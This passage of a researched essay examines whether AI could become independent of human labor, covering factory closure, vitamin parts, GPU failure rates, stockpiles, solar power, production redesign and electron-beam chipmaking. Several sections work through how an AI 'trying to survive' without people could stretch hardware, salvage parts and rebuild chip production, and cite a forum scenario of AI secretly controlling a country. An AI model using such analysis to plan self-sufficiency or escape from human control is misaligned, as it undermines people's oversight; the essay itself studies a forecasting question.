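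These numbers don't apply to Earth, which has rich deposits of copper and many other metals. But the pattern could well hold for human work. Companies generally start with the tasks that are cheapest to automate, so the last ones are likely to be unusually expensive to automate.

### Vitamin parts

Studies from 1979 and 1980 estimated that space factories could reach 90 to 96% closure. These factories would make products such as solar cells rather than copies of themselves, so the figures don't show that a self-replicating factory could do as well. Engineers call the missing 4 to 10% vitamin parts because the factory would have to import them, just as people have to get vitamin C from food. Typical examples are chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

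Friedman points out that 96% closure would reduce the material sent to the Moon by a factor of 25. But a factory that is copying itself could not finish even one copy without imports until closure was complete.

| Closure | Imports per 100-ton copy | Reduction in imports | Copies without imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10-fold | 0 |
| 96% | 4 tons | 25-fold | 0 |
| 99% | 1 ton | 100-fold | 0 |
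| 100% | 0 | Complete | Any number |

Chips top most lists of vitamin parts because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at about 35,000 to 1, so importing chips is far easier than importing the means to make them. Chips are a tiny part of the factory by weight, but the equipment and skills needed to make them instead of importing them could be a large share of the whole effort.

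Freitas and Merkle think this problem would disappear with machines that build things atom by atom. They calculate that one proposed molecular arm, with about 50 parts, could produce its own weight in around four seconds. This is a reason to take Cotra's scenario of tiny self-replicating machines seriously, but it isn't evidence that the scenario would work, because nobody had built such an arm at the time.

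### Growing toward full closure

The small percentage of its materials that an industry can't make itself becomes a large quantity as the industry grows. At 99% closure, an industry needs one ton of imports to double from 100 tons and 1,000 tons of imports to double from 100,000 tons. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposes a lunar industry that starts with low closure and reaches 100% before it becomes large.

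The first shipment to the Moon in their model is 7.7 tons of excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and humanoid robots. This equipment builds a second generation that is cruder and 2.5 times as heavy, because the first lunar alloys are poor. Later generations improve, and the share of their electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% in the third generation to 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth. By then, shipments from Earth total only 12 tons over about 20 years. If the lunar factories never made their own chips, imports would keep growing exponentially.

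The 12-ton plan slows manufacturing to limit imports. The industry stays at around 100 tons until it reaches full closure, and only then grows exponentially. In a second plan, the industry grows as fast as it can from the start, which requires 41 tons from Earth but produces a far larger industry by the end. So whether growth takes off suddenly at full closure depends partly on how much the planners are willing to import before then.

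The model doesn't show that full closure is achievable, because its percentages are targets and its equations cover mass, energy and production time but not skill. People on Earth operate the robots remotely at first. Metzger and colleagues then assume that, after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. That assumption is the main point in dispute about whether AI can become independent of human labor.

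### One ingredient as a control

In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, the engineer Alex Ellery argues that a self-replicating factory needs close to 100% closure in matter, energy and information. He also wants as little human supervision as possible, because the machines would multiply too quickly for people to keep up.

He would solve the chip problem by using vacuum tubes and simple analog circuits instead of chips. A chip plant costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes, so he considers one totally infeasible for a self-replicating system. His team built a circuit with two artificial neurons that steered a small robot around obstacles. A lunar factory can reach closure by giving up modern chips, since simpler substitutes like this might be good enough for a mining robot, but today's AI models could not run on them.

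Ellery also suggests deliberately keeping one import. The factory needs chlorine to make silicone plastics, and the Moon has very little of it, so people could limit how many copies the factory makes by limiting how much salt they send from Earth. Because the factory recycles the chlorine, existing copies could presumably run for a long time without further deliveries, but they couldn't keep multiplying. A missing ingredient can therefore stop reproduction well before it stops operation, even if it makes up a negligible share of the factory's weight.

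### Knowledge that isn't in the manuals

Information closure is harder to measure than matter closure. The NASA team estimated that a full description of its seed factory would take 272 billion bits, or about 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick today. But this estimate covers only what engineers can write down. Freitas and Merkle argue that computer viruses prove full information closure is possible, since they copy themselves without help. This is weak evidence about factories, because a virus only copies a file on a computer that somebody else built.

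Lee's example of a chip industry that loses its staff but keeps its machines and textbooks is about unwritten knowledge. Cotra's reply, that companies will train AI on this knowledge, depends on how much they would gain. She and Lee discussed this with their interviewer, Collier. Lee doubted that replacing the workers would make a chip plant much faster, because he expects that machines already do most of the routine work and people mainly fix the machines when something goes wrong. Cotra answered that the larger gain would come from building more plants, because TSMC isn't expanding quickly enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but suspected that the main obstacle might be transferring the Taiwanese experts' knowledge to new places. If so, Cotra's case is stronger, because companies would have a very strong reason to teach AI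 that knowledge.

The incentive to train AI is probably weaker further up the supply chain. Collier pointed out that chip production relies on thousands of components, and fewer companies would bother to train AI to make each one. Losing the people who know how to make an essential specialized valve, for example, would eventually stop chip production, as would losing the plant's own engineers.

Lee's example may also somewhat overstate the difficulty, because it starts with idle machines and people who have never run them. If AI had already worked alongside the staff for years, it would have records of thousands of past faults and would only need to keep the machines running, which is usually much easier than restarting them. Cotra expects such AI to do an unfamiliar task badly at first, then improve by trial and error. That could work for many faults, provided the early mistakes don't ruin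 equipment the AI can't replace.

### Binder's estimate for the whole economy

A lunar seed factory has to fit on a few rockets, but AI on Earth could draw on the whole economy. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, which is in effect a closure calculation for the whole economy. He uses 2017 US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and equipment each one owns.

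*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical version with 398 industries, explains the method. It assumes that industries reinvest everything they produce, then finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. For example, suppose an economy has a single industry, where each dollar of yearly output uses 45 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacement equipment, and requires 70 cents' worth of equipment in total. The remaining 50 cents can pay for new equipment. At that pace, duplicating all the equipment would take 1.4 years, or about one year if each new machine went to work immediately.

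The calculation replaces workers by adding two industries, robots and computing. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, and one AI server replaces more than 100 workers. After allowing for construction delays and the depletion of mines, output doubles in 1.2 years if factories run at emergency rates and in nine months if they never stop. If people consume part of the output, the doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. The cost of robots and computing has little effect on these times.

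So if machines can do all the work, today's industries could probably make enough of everything, fast enough, to reproduce themselves. But the calculation assumes full automation, so it can't show whether some tasks are impossible to automate at any price. Binder states this assumption explicitly and treats the research needed to create AI and robot workers as already finished.

The tables could also hide missing parts. They measure products in dollars and group millions of them into a few hundred categories, so a cheap but irreplaceable component would not stand out. The calculation also ignores trade, in effect assuming that US industry could make the Dutch lithography machines it now imports. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips might become the bottleneck after a few doublings. The reply was that this is unlikely because chips make up too small a share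 of the equipment, but that a larger industry could contain a hidden bottleneck. A small share of the cost is weak evidence against a bottleneck, though, because vitamin parts are usually a small share too.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* accounts for human labor instead of assuming it away. It traces a product's entire supply chain and measures the share of value that goes to capital rather than workers, as a sign of progress toward self-replicating production. This share is useful for finding supply chains that still employ many people, but it has the same weakness as other automation shares.

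### Labor as the missing part

The last few percent are hard to close on the Moon mainly because a chip plant is too heavy to launch. Industry on Earth already has chip plants. It also makes its own bearings and instruments and generates its own power, so it has full matter and energy closure as long as people are working in it. Human labor is therefore the closest equivalent to a vitamin part for AI. If machines did 96% of the work in every job, AI would need one twenty-fifth as much human labor for the same output, but it would depend just as much on the essential part of the remaining 4%.

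The comparison is imperfect, partly because a factory could run for a while on stored chips, but nobody can store a technician's ability to deal with future faults. Imports to the Moon are also so expensive that engineers have a strong reason to eliminate even the last one, whereas a company on Earth can hire somebody. The NASA team thought full closure was achievable in principle, yet it expected people to keep some factory jobs on Earth for a long time, because certain tasks would be harder to automate than they seemed and human workers would remain cheaper. People could therefore keep doing the last few percent of the work for years after machines became able to do it.

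## Whether stockpiles and long-lived hardware can replace a full supply chain

Stored goods can stand in for a missing task for at least a while, contrary to the third premise of the threshold claim. AI that can't make chips, for example, can still run on the chips it has. If the people who make chips disappeared, AI would survive as long as enough of its hardware lasted until it could make replacements. A production system without full closure could therefore keep going, provided it learned to make its vitamin parts, the ones it can't yet make itself, before its stock of them ran out.

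### Hardware decay and rebuilding time

Suppose the remaining hardware fails at a constant yearly rate λ, and AI needs T years to learn the missing tasks and build the missing plants. The fraction of the hardware that still works after T years is

e^(−λT)

| Yearly failure rate | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 10% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
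| 30% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

Whether 14% is enough depends on how much computing AI needs to plan the rebuilding and control its robots. If it can manage with a fraction m of its original hardware, it has ln(1/m)/λ years to rebuild, where λ is the annual failure rate. If m is 0.1, that is 46 years at a failure rate of 5%, 23 years at 10% and less than 8 years at 30%.

Spares add little time if they run alongside everything else. If 10% of machines fail each year, doubling the hardware adds only seven years, because a larger stock also loses more machines each year. Spares are much more useful if they are switched off and don't age in storage. If AI ran only a tenth of its servers and turned on a spare whenever one failed, it would use up 1% of the original stock a year, and the reserve would last 90 years, compared with 23 if all the servers ran. Some parts deteriorate in storage, so 90 years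 is optimistic. AI could also run its chips more gently. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) suggests reducing the clock speed of unreliable components if that makes them less likely to fail.

Salvage slows the decay further. Suppose each server has two essential parts, one with a failure rate of 5% a year and the other with a rate of 10%. Without repairs, only 22% of the servers still work after ten years. If robots can move good parts from one broken server to another, 37% can still run, because only the less durable part limits the total. There is also a lot to salvage outside AI data centers. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites analysts who point to unused processors in homes, offices, universities and cryptocurrency-mining servers.

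### Measured failure rates

The longest record for GPUs comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) analyzes 19,319 of its GPUs. About 22% had at least one serious failure (an uncorrectable memory error or a lost connection to the rest of the computer) in nearly seven years, or roughly 3.5% a year. The true failure rate was probably somewhat higher, because some GPUs ran for only part of the period, but not every failure was permanent.

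Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE*, assumes a much higher rate of 30% a year, also based on Titan, whose GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That average probably covers only the GPUs that failed. At 30% a year, about 12% of GPUs would have lasted seven years without failing, but 78% of those in Min and colleagues' data had no recorded failure.

Newer AI hardware seems less reliable. During Meta's training of Llama 3, faults in the 16,384 GPUs and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* calculates from this a failure rate of about 9% a year. Meta's later run on 32,000 GPUs had a lower rate. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server held eight GPUs, faults in GPU memory and computing affected about 3% of GPUs a year. Restarting a machine clears some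 of these faults, so neither percentage measures permanent losses.

IBM's hardware failure rates are the most worrying for AI that has to run without people. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI systems, and that many of the failures required repairs by the vendor. The rate may be so high because it covers whole servers, which contain many parts.

Storage and networks last longer. The storage company Backblaze had 31,881 drive failures over 2 million drive-years, or 1.6% a year, according to *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026). At Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

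| Hardware | Failures per year | What counts as a failure | Left after 10 years if every failure were permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan's GPUs | About 3.5% | First serious error | 70% |
| Meta's GPUs (Llama 3) | About 9% | Interruption due to a GPU fault | 41% |
| IBM's AI systems | 24–60% | Hardware failure, often needing the vendor | 0.2–9% |
| Backblaze's hard drives | 1.6% | Failure or precautionary removal | 85% |
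| Alibaba's network links | 0.7% | Link failure | 93% |

All these figures come from sites with staff, and hardware would probably fail faster without staff. Cooling caused only 0.3% of the interruptions in Meta's later run, but technicians were there to maintain it. On Titan, GPUs at the top of each cabinet, farthest from where the cold air came in, failed more often than those at the bottom. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, describe a memory error on the Delta supercomputer that persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring the GPU closely enough to reset it. AI could do that monitoring itself, but it would need robots to unblock a coolant pipe.

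### Failures that strike everything at once

The formula assumes a constant failure rate and machines that fail independently. Amer and Long find that neither is true of hard drives. Failure rates fall early in a drive's life and rise again as it ages. For eight recent models, they project that 90 to 98% of drives will survive five years and 52 to 90% will survive fifteen. For one model, the fifteen-year figure ranges from 52 to 79% depending on future failure rates. Only 2% of the data comes from drives more than eight years old, so any forecast for a 20-year race is mostly extrapolation.

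A shared defect can ruin a stockpile that would be large enough at average failure rates. Of Backblaze's drives of one Seagate model, 2.7% failed in 2012, 5.4% in 2013 and 47.2% in 2014. Identical spares might have had the same defect. The operators of the Titan supercomputer had to rework its GPUs three times (Ostrouchov et al., 2020, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*). At Meta, a firmware bug switched some solid-state drives to read-only mode. Mixing hardware models would protect AI against some of these faults but make salvage harder, because fewer parts would be interchangeable.

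A data center can also stop while nearly all its chips still work. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, and none began with a GPU error. Three were due to the network, two to the file system, two to maintenance and one to a tornado that disturbed the power supply. Each time, engineers had to restart the system. AI could probably handle a software restart, but it would need robots on site to deal with storm damage.

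### Accounting lives and physical lives

Much of the public argument about how long AI chips last is about when it pays to replace them. Companies spread the cost of a server over its "useful life", an accounting estimate that doesn't show when the server will stop working. Amazon extended its estimate from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, the company says it cut the estimate from six years to five for some servers because technology was improving faster, particularly in AI.

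Estimates of one to three years are also common. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* attributes such short lives to obsolescence and physical wear. Tom's Hardware cites an unnamed Google architect who thought heavily used GPUs would last three years at most. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces that quotation to an anonymous investor's post, which was probably based on a paid interview. He notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The analysts Ma cites say Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity.

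The evidence for longer physical lives is much stronger, and physical life matters most in this race because an obsolete chip can still do useful work when no new ones are available. The five to seven years that AI Impacts gives for a GPU may therefore be too short for well-cooled hardware. Efficiency would still matter if electricity were scarce. Goedecke cites a claim that Nvidia's B100 does five times as much work as an A100 for twice the power, so AI would then run its newest chips first and keep the older ones in reserve.

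### Electricity runs out first

Chips that could last 20 years are no use if most of the grid goes dark within about a day, as Una estimated, and the diesel runs out soon after. AI would therefore need a power source that could run unattended, and would need it in place before the people left.

Solar power is the most promising source. Panels are usually designed to last 25 to 30 years, and most keep working after that, though their output gradually falls. But the inverters that convert their current and the batteries that store their energy typically need replacing after 10 to 15 years. Large transformers often last several decades, but AI that lost one might have no way to make another.

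The amount of solar power needed is a bigger problem at first. A server with eight GPUs uses about 10 kilowatts. Where panels average a fifth of their maximum output, running one server around the clock takes about 50 kilowatts of panels, plus batteries for the night. A 100-megawatt data center would need 500 megawatts of panels. Unless somebody had built that beforehand, AI could power only a small part of its hardware, though it could keep the rest as spares.

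### Could a few robots rebuild industry?

The time needed to rebuild is much more uncertain than the failure rate. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, guesses that AI could build a robotic economy in about a year, with chip plants as the main difficulty. But in that scenario AI secretly controls a country and can still use the country's people and industry. Cotra and Lee discussed a closer comparison, a chip industry without staff, which Lee thought could take decades to restart. At an annual failure rate of 10%, about 90% of the hardware would be left after one year and 5% after 30.

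Readers of the LessWrong post debated whether AI could start with almost nothing. One imagined a single AI server with a solar panel and a remote-controlled robot in an otherwise empty world. The robot builds a crude second robot from old car parts, and the number of robots keeps doubling. This reader thought chips would be much harder to replace than solar panels, but argued that today's supply chains are a poor guide to how hard, because companies design them to produce cheaply at large scale. AI could accept a much slower and more expensive method if it were simpler.

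Another reader replied that advanced manufacturing is too complex and precise for this, and that the robot and its panels would wear out long before it could make a chip. Each copy of the robot would also be less reliable and dexterous than the last.

The outcome depends on whether the robots' quality falls from one generation to the next. Suppose the first robot builds two copies before it breaks, and robots in each later generation build only 80% as many copies as those in the one before. The next four generations would average 2, 3.2, 4.1 and 4.2 robots, after which the numbers would shrink toward zero. If quality stayed the same, the tenth generation after the first robot would have 1,024 robots. AI might be able to improve its designs fast enough to offset the loss, as Metzger and colleagues assume for their lunar factories, but nobody has shown this with salvaged parts.

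Today's robots are a poor starting point. Lee describes prototypes that cost perhaps a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A robot that wore out one elbow motor a week would need 520 in ten years. Salvaged cars contain plenty of motors, but probably few that would suit a robot's arm.

The first reader's optimism also depends on how much computing it takes to control a robot. He believed that human-level intelligence needs fairly little, but noted that some people expect each robot to need 10,000 high-quality GPUs. With 100,000 GPUs running, AI could control 100,000 robots if each needed one GPU, but only ten if each needed 10,000. With ten robots, it might never salvage enough chips to expand.

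Both readers agreed that AI would be safer waiting until it was self-sufficient. The first conceded that an AI with only a few robots would be vulnerable to accidents until it had backups, though he added that waiting carries risks too. Starting with more robots would help a lot. If each robot had an even chance of breaking before it finished a copy of itself, and failures were independent, a group of ten would all fail only about once in a thousand attempts. As companies deploy more general-purpose robots, this kind of recovery becomes more plausible, even if people still do essential work in the supply chain.

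### How buffers move the threshold

With stockpiles, AI becomes independent once its hardware can last longer than it would take to rebuild the supply chain, which can happen before AI can make everything it needs. Suppose rebuilding would take AI 30 years today, and advances in automation cut that by two years every year. Without any buffer, AI would become independent in 15 years, when the rebuilding time reached zero. It would become independent in 10 years if its hardware and power supply could last 10 years without people, and in five if they could last 20.

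The date when AI could do without human labor is hard to predict, because halving the hardware's failure rate doubles how long a stockpile lasts. An individual AI would either rebuild the supply chain before its hardware ran out or fail to, but its chances would improve gradually as robots, off-grid power and stocks of chips accumulated. People could see much of this buildup, so they might get some of the warning that the threshold claim rules out.

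The third premise still holds for any task that AI could not learn without people, because a larger stockpile would only postpone the end. It also holds in practice wherever the stock runs out before AI can learn the task. The supply that runs out first sets the limit, so AI with 20 years' worth of chips and three days' worth of diesel has three days to find another source of power.

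## Redesigning production so that hard human tasks disappear

The time AI would need to rebuild its supply chain depends partly on how many tasks the chain contains. If a task is too hard for a machine, engineers can sometimes change the product or the method so that the task is no longer needed. This conflicts with the threshold claim's second premise, that the list of tasks never changes.

Tesla tried to automate a task before eliminating it. The Model 3's battery pack had fiberglass mats on top, and the company built a robot with a vision system to place them. In Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), chief executive Elon Musk recalled that the robot often failed and kept stopping the production line, because human hands are far better at picking up fluff. He then asked whether the car needed the mats at all. Tesla tested a car with and without them, found no difference in cabin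 noise, and got rid of both the mats and the robot.

### Removing a task and automating it

Removing a task reduces dependence on people as much as automating it does, and it can also improve the production line. In the earlier O-ring example, nine tasks have a quality of 0.99 and the tenth only 0.5, so output is 46% of its full value. If a machine is doing the tenth task, removing that task would raise output to 91%. Even if the redesigned product were worth a fifth less, output would be 73%.

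Removing human tasks also makes the share of work automated even less informative. If people do ten of the 1,000 tasks in a chain and engineers design all ten away, the chain goes from 99% to 100% automated, although no machine can do anything new.

Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks in their growth model fixed. They treat an invention such as the GPS-guided tractor as a new way to do an old task, so it has the same effect as making a worker or machine more productive at that task. They fix the list because, when tasks are complements, adding a task adds a possible weak link and could easily reduce output. They also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, but it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

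Whether the list of tasks changes depends on how broadly we describe them. Tesla's line no longer needs anyone to place the mats, so that task is gone, but making a quiet car is still a task. The second premise can therefore be true of broad tasks and false of the specific jobs that people do in a factory.

Robots may never have to learn the hardest human job, because production could be redesigned to do without it. Forecasters who work from a fixed list of specific jobs can miss this and assume that AI will depend on people until a robot can do the hardest one.

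### How long redesign has taken

Processing tomatoes, used for ketchup and sauce, are probably the clearest case. Workers in California used to pick them gently by hand. In 1942 Jack Hanna, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, began breeding a tomato that would ripen uniformly and survive machine harvesting, as UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors* recounts. The engineer Coby Lorenzen joined him seven years later to work on the harvester. After many failures they had a working machine in 1959, according to UC Davis' *Remaking Tomatoes for Robotic Harvesters*. The new tomato was blocky so it wouldn't roll off. The variety took 20 years to develop, and few people supported the idea at first, according to UC Davis' *Gordie C. Hanna*.

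Adoption was much faster. By 1963 growers feared losing 80% of their cheap picking labor because a guest-worker program seemed likely to end. The industry then mechanized "almost overnight", according to UC Davis. The share of tomatoes picked by machine in the 1950s would have shown almost no progress, even though the hardest part of the work was nearly finished.

Hanna and Lorenzen made a picker's touch unnecessary instead of building a machine that had it. They could do so because the product tolerated the change. The new tomato was bland, but FERN points out that it went into foods with plenty of sugar and salt. People still pick many fresh tomatoes by hand. Workers also remained in the fields with the harvester. A photograph from about 1985 in The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021) shows several people riding on one.

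The shipping container removed a different kind of handwork, in which dockworkers stowed sacks, barrels and crates in a ship's hold piece by piece. In 1956 the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker, and cranes could lift each one whole. Ships, cranes, trucks and ports all had to change to handle containers, and international standard sizes came only in the late 1960s. People still had to pack the containers, usually at a factory or warehouse. Because much of the handling had moved inland, a port could employ far fewer people, but the whole chain depended on manual work as much as before.

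The same caution applies to design for assembly, which means simplifying a product to make it easier to put together. Tesla (2018) told shareholders that final assembly of the Model 3 took fewer than 50 steps, about 70% fewer than on a conventional line. The Model 3 had one standard body frame, compared with more than 80 for the older Model S, and its wiring weighed half as much as an average vehicle's. Tesla said this simpler design made more automation possible. Some of the missing steps may have moved to suppliers or to earlier stages of production, but removing wiring from the design eliminates the work of installing it.

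Circuit boards, which every AI server contains, went through a similar change. Many components once had wire legs that workers or machines pushed through holes in the board. From the 1980s, manufacturers switched widely to flat components that a machine can place on the surface. The switch required new components, boards and soldering methods. Large connectors often still have legs, though, and people insert some of them by hand.

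### Machines that suit machines

Much of the AI supply chain may need skilled hands only because people designed it around workers who have them. Binder makes this argument about all production today. A robot doesn't need fingers to hold a drill if the drill is bolted to its arm. His growth estimate assumes the production methods of 2017, which he considers a poor fit for robots, so he expects redesign to make growth considerably faster.

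Lee, who is much more skeptical about robots, makes a similar concession. In his interview with Cotra, they discuss robots that are cheap and reliable but have bad hands. Lee thinks such robots could still do most tasks, though "you have to redesign all the machines in the world to have bigger knobs". Bigger knobs would make human tasks easier for robots without removing the tasks. The redesign could bring independence forward by years if hands turn out to be the main obstacle, but replacing or modifying that much equipment would be an enormous job, and people would probably do most of it.

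In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes having AI design the product, the machines that make it and the factory together, so that each suits the others. He argues that it is a mistake to picture advanced manufacturing as factories full of humanoid robots, because such robots are expensive, clumsy and slow.

Drexler's main example is a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A thousand general-purpose robots could each build whole products, or the product could pass along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If robots and devices took the same time per motion, the two setups would produce at the same rate. But Drexler supposes that a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, which gives the chain 1,000 times the output for the same money.

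Chains like this are already common in mass production. They are not universal because designing all the specialized devices and making their parts is often too expensive. Drexler expects AI to take over the design work, while computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers make the parts. As an early example, he cites a Chinese company that claimed AI-assisted engineering had cut the cost of its chess-playing robot from about $40,000 to $1,000. This is only one company's claim about a toy, but it illustrates the kind of redesign he has in mind.

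Drexler's argument gives stronger support for a fall in production costs than for an end to reliance on human labor. He considers assembling unique parts into new production machines one of the hardest jobs to automate, but also one of the least important because it happens rarely. A rare task can still be essential, though, and Drexler expects producers to rely on human labor where they need it.

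Repairs are the other difficulty. If each of the 1,000 devices broke down once every 10,000 hours, something in the chain would fail about every ten hours. Designers could help a lot by planning from the start for standard modules that a simple robot could swap. But a chain of specialized devices works best when it repeats the same motions millions of times, and faults are rarely that predictable.

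### Making chips without the most advanced machines

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are an obvious part of the chain to eliminate, since only ASML makes them and they need so many technicians. The easiest way would be to use older chips. LaPedus notes in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* that ordinary optical machines can make chips down to the 7-nanometer generation, which includes Nvidia's A100. By the figures Goedecke cites, an AI that used A100s would need about two and a half times as much electricity as with the newer B100. It wouldn't need EUV, but it would still need the optical machines, which are also very complex and come from only a few companies.

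Electron-beam lithography is a more radical alternative. An EUV machine shines light through a mask, a template of the circuit, to print the pattern on a silicon wafer. An electron-beam machine draws the pattern directly on the wafer, so it removes the mask as well. Some of these machines can draw features smaller than 5 nanometers, compared with 13 for a standard EUV machine. According to *Multi e-beam direct write* (de Boer, 2023), the problem since the 1970s has always been speed, not resolution. Chipmakers already use machines with many electron beams to make their masks.

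Electron-beam machines are also easier to build than EUV machines. A research institute at Zhejiang University has developed a commercial electron-beam machine for quantum chips that matches the precision of mainstream equipment, according to the Hangzhou government's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025). No university has built an EUV machine that could run in a chip plant.

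Electron-beam writing is far slower than EUV lithography. The Dutch company Mapper built a machine with 65,000 beams, which Steggemann (2018) credits with more than 450 wafers a month. A recent EUV machine handles 220 an hour, according to Hummler, or about 160,000 a month if it never stops. Matching it would take around 350 of Mapper's machines, and they drew coarser patterns. Under Tennant's law, which *Improving the Resolution and Throughput of Achromatic Talbot Lithography* (2018) describes, halving the feature size makes direct writing 32 times slower. If the features had to be a quarter as wide as Mapper's, writing them would take about 1,000 times as long, so some 350,000 electron-beam machines would be needed to match one EUV machine.

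No company would build that, but an AI trying to survive might not need to match EUV. Suppose it runs on 100,000 chips and loses 10% of them a year. If a wafer holds 60 chips and needs 50 passes through the machine, replacing the losses takes about 8,300 passes a year. Two machines as fast as Mapper's could do that for chips with coarse features. With features a quarter as wide, it would take about 1,600 machines, or fewer if only some layers needed the finest patterns. These numbers are illustrative and ignore faulty chips, but they suggest that slowness is a much bigger problem for a chip industry that has to compete than for an AI that only has to replace failed chips.

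Competition also explains why nobody has built this simpler supply chain in advance. ASML agreed to buy Mapper's intellectual property after Mapper went into liquidation in 2018. The newest machine LaPedus describes has 18 columns, each with its own beam, and is about ten times as productive as a single-beam machine. However, its maker is aiming at specialized products instead of leading-edge processors. SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* calculates that one $225 million EUV machine can produce more than $650 million of finished wafers a year, which gives chipmakers little reason to abandon EUV. There is still some incentive to replace it, and the article covers a startup, Substrate, that hopes to do so with X-rays. But a startup seeking cheaper wafers will not necessarily design a process that is easy to run without people.

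Even a perfect substitute for EUV would remove only one weak link. A chip plant has hundreds or thousands of specialized machines that perform thousands of steps, as *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* points out, and it has to keep its air almost free of dust. Slower lithography would not simplify the etching or the supply of pure chemicals, and it would add the work of maintaining the electron-beam machines. If each of the 1,600 machines needed one day of maintenance a month, about 53 would be down for maintenance on any given day.

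### When companies automate too much

Redesign can also replace one weak link with another, as car companies have learned at great expense. NASA's lunar engineers found that each machine they added to fill a gap needed parts of its own.

General Motors spent $42 billion between 1980 and 1987 re-equipping old factories and building new ones, according to the University of Texas. Its Hamtramck plant in Detroit opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 automated vehicles for moving parts. The University of Texas' *Results*, which draws on press coverage of the time, describes robots that smashed cars, sprayed paint everywhere and dismembered each other. Supervising the machines had become the weak link, because the computers monitoring the equipment produced more data than the workers had time to read, and nobody made the necessary adjustments in time.

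Toyota took the opposite approach when it began managing an old GM plant in Fremont, California, for a joint venture. It left the plant fairly low-tech, organized the workers into flexible teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a problem, according to the University of Texas' *Failure Reasons*. The plant therefore relied on people to notice faults, a task the computers at Hamtramck had made harder.

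Tesla's experience in 2018 is better documented, because the company reported it while it was happening. For months, its battery module line held back production of the whole car. In its letter to shareholders, Tesla admitted "adding too much automation too quickly" and said it had brought back manual or partly manual work on parts of that line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of final assembly. Using several partly automated lines, it largely overcame the battery bottleneck, and in April it built 2,270 cars in a week. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’* (Korosec, 2018) reported that Musk went further and called excessive automation a mistake.

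Jones and Tonetti rule out such reversals by assuming that a task never goes back to people once machines have taken it over. They defend this as plausible for periods of a decade or more, and it may well be. Tesla called its own retreat temporary and said that most of its automation was working well. GM has also kept adding robots. Weber (2026) reports in *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City* that the company recently deployed more of them at Factory Zero, the Detroit site where its robots once smashed cars.

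But reversals matter for independence even if they last only a few months. Tesla could try an ambitious design because it had workers to call on when the design failed, and AI on its own would have none. A new process would therefore have to run for a long time without human help before anyone could be confident that it had removed the need for people. But as long as workers are available, a company losing money on a stopped line has a strong reason to send them in.

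## General-purpose robots and the automation of many tasks at once

Engineers usually eliminate human tasks a few at a time, by redesigning how the work is done. A robot with skilled hands could take over many at once, because people still do much of the work in factories, mines and power stations simply because machines are bad at handling objects. The threshold claim's fourth premise, that machines take over the tasks one at a time, would then be false. Machines could very suddenly become able to do all the remaining work, though robots would still have to reach the places where people now do it.

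### How a shared ability changes the odds

Suppose people still do 100 essential tasks, and there is a 95% chance for each that machines will be able to do it by some date. If the tasks are independent, so that progress on one doesn't help with the others, the chance that machines will be able to do all of them by then is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6%. If all 100 tasks depend on the same missing ability, the chance is 95%.

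On average, five tasks are left for people in both cases. But if the tasks are independent, a few will almost always be left, while if they all depend on the same ability, either none or all 100 will be. A forecast of the average share of tasks automated would be 95% in both cases, so it would not show this difference.

The difference in timing can be decades. Suppose each task's chance of still needing a person halves every five years. Machines then reach a 50% chance of being able to do every task about 31 years later if the tasks are independent than if they all depend on one shared ability.

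Real tasks are probably somewhere in between. The table shows four ways in which the same 100 tasks could be related.

| How the tasks are related | Chance for each task | Chance for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 0.6% |
| One shared ability, and a separate 1% risk of some other obstacle for each task | 95% | 35% |
| Ten unrelated abilities, each needed for ten tasks | 95% | 60% |
| One shared ability | 95% | 95% |

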